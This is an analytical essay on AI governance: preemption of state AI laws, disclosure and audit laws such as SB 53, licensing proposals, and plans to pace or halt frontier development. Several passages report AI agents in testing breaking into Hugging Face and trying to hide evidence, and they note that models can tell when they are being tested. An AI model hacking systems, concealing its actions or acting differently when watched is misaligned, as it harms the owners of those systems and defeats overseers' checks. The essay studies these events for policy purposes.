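The smaller one is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent, multiplies the two percentages to get a 3 percent gain, and applies it to the $1.3 trillion. This calculation works only if an extra 20 out of every 100 workers start using AI. If 50 already use it and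 adoption rises by a fifth, only 10 more start, and the gain is 1.5 percent. Wagener offers no evidence for the 20 percent, and he assumes contractors would pass on all their savings to the government.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, which is about $660 billion a year. Federal revenue is usually about 17.3 percent of output, so the government would collect an extra $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade. Wagener attributes all of this revenue from AI to preemption, so he is in effect assuming that state laws would otherwise eliminate all of AI's economic benefit. If they eliminated a tenth of it, preemption would raise about $56 billion over the decade.

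Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four forecasts. That makes it conservative about AI, but he wasn't as cautious about the damage that state laws do. He also leaves out the value of any harm those laws would prevent. In another analysis for CCIA, he put the savings at up to $269 billion, less than half of this estimate. These problems would make the higher estimate unconvincing even if it hadn't come from CCIA, which, as CFO Dive noted, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

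### Why states object to a freeze

Defenders of state laws answer that states are acting because Congress hasn't. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued in 2025 that the federal government cannot both refuse to regulate AI and forbid states from regulating it. It thought such a ban might be illegal. This objection is strong against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws, but weaker against a bill that gives developers federal duties.

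A freeze can also outlast the technology that lawmakers had in mind. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". CCIA's paper does not make this argument but supports it, noting that generative AI tools for the public were only three years old and had already improved vastly. If Congress had imposed a ten-year moratorium in July 2025, states could not have passed laws in response when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face a year later.

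### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the attempt to put that moratorium in a budget bill, which needed only 51 votes in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption is weaker than that margin suggests. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to bad drafting and procedural problems. Cruz still wanted a moratorium that December, as did President Trump and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2025).

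Trump then tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost money can pressure a state. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

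In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan response, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

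*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) presents the draft as a way to make the leading state standards national. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, criticised its preemption clause.

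Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback, and Public Knowledge now supported the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

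### What section 9(b) would forbid

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks (including how developers test for them), outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reports to government about safety incidents. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which would include ordinary negligence law, so the clause is not a liability shield. They could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

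The clause seems to cover existing state safety laws, because it bars enforcement and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as its targets. However, the bill doesn't define "new", and existing laws would survive if the word meant "passed after this act".

The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objected in a statement on its website that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to build. The bill's deadlines partly support this objection. Preemption under Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks and get their first audit. During that year,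 states could not enforce their versions of those duties. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, asked for state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors would give up little by making that change, since developers would still end up with one set of rules.

The bill also leaves a gap for smaller developers. The federal duties would apply only above the bill's compute threshold, but section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state therefore couldn't require a company just below the threshold to report a dangerous incident, even though federal law wouldn't require it either. The gap could widen, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The reporting clause also covers "safety or security incidents" in general, not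 just catastrophic ones, so on a plain reading it could block a state rule requiring developers to report a medical chatbot's mistakes.

### Utah's bill under each version

For example, Fiefia's HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House opposed, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with at least a million monthly users and chatbots that minors could foreseeably use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

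The executive order would have left all of this in place unless Utah lost in court, though it could have cost the state broadband money. The table shows how the four proposals in Congress would affect each part of the bill. Some entries are inferences from a summary of the proposal.

| Federal proposal | Safety plan | Incident reports | Child protection plan | Whistleblower suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
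| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Probably void | Probably void | Probably void | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Void for three years | Probably void for three years | Probably stands | Probably void for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Void | Void, except perhaps for harm to minors | Stands | Probably stands |
| Floor redraft, November 2026 | Stands if more protective | Stands if more protective | Stands | Probably stands |

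Trahan published a summary of the redraft on 19 November, but not the full text. The redraft would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, but Utah's safety plan requirement might still not survive. The July bill would require a plan from frontier developers that had earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, whereas HB 286 set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill would also require yearly audits, which Utah lawmakers were still considering. If the redraft keeps those terms, the federal rule would probably protect the public better, and people in Utah would lose little if their own rule were preempted.

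A federal floor offers the industry much less than a ceiling. A company that follows the federal law will usually satisfy any weaker state law too, so removing the weaker law saves it little, and the stricter laws that cost it money would remain. If Congress matched the strongest state protections, as Alan Butler of EPIC wants, states would have less reason to add their own rules, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts.

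### Who decides what is "more protective"

Section 9 of the July bill doesn't name anyone to judge state laws, and the summary of the redraft leaves open who would apply its new test. Unless the final text gives the task to an agency, the courts would do it. A developer could sue to block a state law, or wait until the state enforced it and argue that federal law had displaced it.

Judges would sometimes find it hard to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report any serious incident, while a state gave them 24 hours but required reports only when someone had died. A court might keep the shorter deadline for deaths and apply the federal rule to everything else, or it might compare the two laws as a whole and strike down the state's. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by stating that courts must compare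 laws one duty at a time, and that a state law counts as more protective if it covers more developers, requires more information or sets a shorter deadline. Without such a test, developers could challenge even strong state laws and delay them for years.

### A split within both parties

HB 286 passed a Utah House committee with no votes against it. After the White House objected on 12 February, the bill died in the Republican-led state Senate, though Fiefia says he withdrew it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Voters may have chosen him for reasons other than his AI bill, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

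Other Republicans share his objection. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats are divided too. Trahan co-wrote the June draft, but the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including her fellow Democrat Ted Lieu, said it could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Fiefia and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act agree on more than their dispute suggests. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, roughly as section 9 does.

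In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues reported that he had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December. The incoming Democratic majorities may prefer her version, but they would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to make it law. None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session.

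## What do disclosure, audit and licensing rules require of developers?

Disclosure, audit and licensing rules let a company keep building advanced AI if it meets certain conditions, so they fall between shielding developers and stopping them. The mildest are unenforceable promises, and the strictest would require a permit before training. The table lists the main examples from least to most demanding. Companies or governments have adopted all of them except the last, a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in April 2024.

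| Measure | What a developer must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | Monitor its models, use an outside auditor, give a board committee oversight | The company and its auditor | Nothing under the accord itself |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The state emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
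| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus an outside audit | The auditor and the state | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | The European AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
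| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Get permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment | A new federal agency | Refusal of a permit; civil and criminal liability |

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about today's frontier models, despite its title. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call all AI "super intelligence".

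Each company promised four layers of checks, according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team would confirm that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess it independently. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by measuring different things.

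Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. In a negligence case, a claimant could argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, because all six signers promised to.

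The administration's other main request, made in a June executive order, is also voluntary. Developers would give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

Jay Clayton, who heads a federal task force on AI, is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

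### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much tougher safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

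Newsom then convened a group of experts, which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would design and publish their own safety practices, and the state would check their claims. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, revised a newer bill, SB 53, to follow this advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September.

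SB 53's lighter burden on developers better explains why Newsom signed it. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it concentrated on the largest models, applies to SB 53 too. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no general ban on releasing risky models. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the law, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory. It also followed the advice of the governor's experts. Anthropic backed it and, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, liked that it relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

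California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The duty to report on internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face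 were still in testing.

The developer chooses its own safety thresholds, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework. This gives it a reason to promise little. A company that promises ten demanding tests and runs nine could face a penalty, but it is hard to prove that a company has violated a vague framework. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem, because journalists, customers and rival companies can see who promised less. The maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

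Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, because most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been hurt, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents did try to hide evidence, but lawyers could argue over whether they met the rest of that test. The law needs a broader definition, since it leaves unclear whether the year's best-known AI accident counts. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, also wants California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

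Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An earlier version of RAISE counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 has no such limits, so developers in California have to consider a wider range of risks.

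### What an auditor can check

Under a disclosure law, officials depend heavily on what a company writes about itself. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside auditor. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that auditors examine both whether a developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because the auditor can ask for proof that the company ran the tests it promised. The auditor also needs a standard for judging whether those tests were adequate, but experts are still working out how to test for many of the dangers.

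Auditors also need to be independent. There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditing firm that loses one client over a harsh report may lose much of its income. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that address this problem. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

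### The EU's stronger powers

The EU AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the stricter category. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how a company can comply. Companies can decline to sign the code but must still meet the act's requirements. According to Winter and Bullock, the code calls for a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Some of this information goes to the European AI Office rather than the public, so it can be more sensitive than what a company would publish in California.

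Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. That is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation, and large enough to affect whether a company delays a release. EU developers still don't need permission to train or release a model.

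According to Winter and Bullock, the act's focus on models also causes confusion. When a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model, with a full set of duties, or only a new version of the old one.

### Permission before training

Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into four tiers, according to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi. Models trained with less than 10^24 operations would initially face no restrictions. Above that level, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of several tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to stop training and report it.

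Systems with dangerous capabilities, or close to the frontier, would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. For a training permit, a developer would have to explain what the system should be able to do, why that is safe, and how the developer would keep it from escaping. A deployment permit would require evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended and a plan for shutting it down. A substantial change would require a new application. For specialised tools such as weather forecasting models, a form of less than two pages would be enough.

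Licensing is the only measure in the table that could stop a dangerous training run before it starts. The bill leaves the exact permit requirements to the agency, which would score each application on factors including the applicant's reputation. The blogger thezvi worries that officials could reward favoured companies or punish those they dislike. Fixed rules would reduce that danger, but a reckless company could satisfy them while ignoring their purpose. thezvi sees this as a real dilemma and would prefer more of the bill's standards to be hard requirements. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the whole scheme as an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech in advance.

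### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build up their ability to regulate later, an approach they call radical optionality. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, but that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee it because of its military uses, and that governments need years to prepare.

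On this view, rules written too early are likely to cover the wrong things and are hard to change. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million looked sensible in 2024, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research and so overstates the fall in costs, but a fixed threshold can still go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition. SB 53 only partly does this, since a state department will recommend changes every year but the legislature has to pass them.

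One proposal is for governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. This would include collecting confidential reports from developers, arranging audits, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts, testing models and helping companies guard against theft. Its proponents argue that these measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

Winter and Bullock are mostly right that these measures would do little to slow innovation. They estimate that a reporting rule drafted under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Taxpayers would pay for hiring experts. Audits would take more of a developer's time, as Winter and Bullock concede, and strict security against foreign spies could slow researchers down.

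Better security directly reduces the chance of theft, but a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, and that often means delay. Suppose a government tests ten new models and finds that one could help people make a biological weapon. If the developer spends three months adding safeguards, the risk falls but the model comes out late. If it releases the model anyway, the test has not reduced the risk. The other nine models can go ahead, so testing causes at most three months of delay in total, whereas a compulsory three-month wait for all ten would cause 30. Testing can therefore make models safer with less delay, as long as it catches the dangerous one. That is harder to rely on now that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

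The plan is also vague about who would act in an emergency. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broad emergency powers because governments might abuse them. They cite a case in which, in their view, the US Department of War misused wartime powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. But without such powers, an agency that discovered a dangerous model might have to wait for Congress, which by their count passed only 27 laws in 2023. They do suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specific happens. For example, Congress could decide now that any model that reaches a certain level of skill at designing weapons needs approval before release. Such a rule would barely affect developers until a model reached the threshold. But Congress would first have to agree on the threshold and the conditions for approval, which are among the hard decisions that radical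 optionality is supposed to postpone.

People who want strict rules now could also use Winter and Bullock's argument about spending. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless because the stakes are so high. If the stakes justify that, it is fair to ask why they don't also justify a few months' delay. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would carry on with the research, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a disaster such as a pandemic. The case for waiting to impose strict rules depends much more on those two claims than on the low cost of preparing.

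### Too weak, or a gift to incumbents?

Critics of disclosure laws can point out that SB 53 lets a developer release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own framework. The law's protection for whistleblowers is also limited. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed it to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. General California law protects other employees who report a violation, but a company can create serious danger without breaking any law. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, so an ordinary engineer who reported the danger might have had no protection.

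Ziosi replies that SB 53 is a first step, meant to produce evidence for better laws. That is a good defence if legislators have time to use the evidence before a catastrophe, but it won't persuade people who expect the first serious failure to be irreversible.

Other critics worry about cost, but disclosure has support even among free-market groups. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Critics more often suspect that leading companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that these companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law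 fits that theory.

SB 53 has exemptions for smaller developers, so it costs incumbents more than their challengers. This doesn't fit well with the view that large companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors. A large company may still support such a law because it also binds its large rivals, which could otherwise save money by taking less care.

The charge that regulation favors established companies is much stronger against licensing. An established company could show officials a long safety record, while a newcomer would have to raise money for chips and staff without knowing whether it would get a permit. The model bill offers small businesses some relief from application fees, but those fees would be a minor part of the cost of building a frontier model. Clear requirements and quick decisions would help newcomers more.

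Incumbents could also benefit from the White House accord, even though it is voluntary. The six signers agreed to meet and set safety standards. If courts treat those standards as the measure of reasonable care, smaller companies could be liable for failing to meet rules that their largest competitors wrote.

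## What would slowing or halting AI development involve?

People who want to slow or halt AI development think frontier AI development as a whole is moving too fast for safety research to keep up. Licensing might not solve this, because a licensing office could stop one company from training one dangerous model while every other company carried on.

A company can pause on its own, but it then decides when to resume, and its rivals keep going. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or countries accept common limits, such as a waiting period between models, but continue developing AI. An enforced halt would stop everyone from training AI above a set threshold until scientists had good reason to think that more powerful systems would be safe. Such a halt could last decades and would need a treaty, inspectors and penalties.

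### The open letters

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause for six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, and no government forced one to. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. That is a fair objection to a pause for research, but a weaker one to a pause for writing rules, which people can do whatever the models are capable of.

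In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Work on ordinary AI could continue. But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a law based on the statement would need a limit that officials can measure, such as the 10^25 operations in the House bill.

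The next appeal came from more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives and wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. Because they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, OpenAI could endorse the letter without changing its plans. In its statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI described a need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

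### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

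He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so the evaluators could check how it trains models as well as what it releases. Banks similarly sometimes have government supervisors on site. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

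Anthropic immediately committed to giving independent evaluators full access, and OpenAI soon did the same. The later steps depend on these evaluators, because companies have little reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down unless someone independent can inspect the rival's work. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the developers have so far given evaluators only some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

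In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law, including the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations of AI a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The outline would also let regulators block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield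 of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that this would work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become.

Other critics distrust Amodei's proposal because he runs Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would therefore benefit Anthropic. Amodei answers that the law should set the limits, not companies. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. If so, Anthropic has lobbied for much less than Amodei's essay proposes.

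### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its model training in July because of the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The company later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

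Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to this work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also held back some advanced models from general release.

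Development continued in Anthropic's smaller research projects, and the company had announced two new models on 9 November. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance as far in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have in about 92 weeks at its old speed. The delay may well make the next model safer, but it offsets only a small part of the acceleration that worries Amodei.

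He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is also why a company can't pause alone for long. If it falls behind, its rivals determine how fast AI advances, and its caution affects a smaller share of the AI that people use.

### Agreeing on a common limit

OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do.

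OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is attractive because developers already calculate it and it tends to improve steadily as models grow. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at planning a cyberattack.

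OpenAI's plan also names nobody to check the scores and sets no penalty for exceeding a limit. An agreement between companies would have legal problems too, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce or when to release products. A pact to slow down could look like a cartel even if its purpose were safety. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on reducing that risk, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A law that set the limits would avoid much of the problem.

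Elon Musk suggested a weaker measure. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but do little about accidents during testing, and a company could still use the unreleased model to build its successor.

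In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The government would decide in advance what level of automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The group is unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but it fears that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on datacenters.

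### How an enforced halt would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prepare for a much more drastic step, a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls MIRI's favoured scenario "Off Switch and Halt". Countries would first build the off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed for a halt, and would use it later if they had the political will. People who doubt that AI will escape control could still support building the off switch, because the monitoring it requires would also help stop terrorists from misusing AI.

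In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the ban, governments would have to know where the chips are. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them, so officials could trace new ones from the factory and search for those already sold. The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, to keep it in a registered datacenter. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. A set of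 chips small enough to avoid registration would therefore be of little use for evading the ban.

Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. This is harder than counting them, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, which inspectors could measure. They could also repeat a sample of the recorded calculations and see whether the results matched. Companies and armed forces would want to keep their data secret, so inspectors would need methods that reveal little beyond whether someone is training a forbidden model.

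Countries would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. To detect violations, inspectors could interview researchers, and governments could protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the design, because a few people working privately on a better training method are harder to detect than a large datacenter. It would also restrict scientific freedom far more than a rule about chips would.

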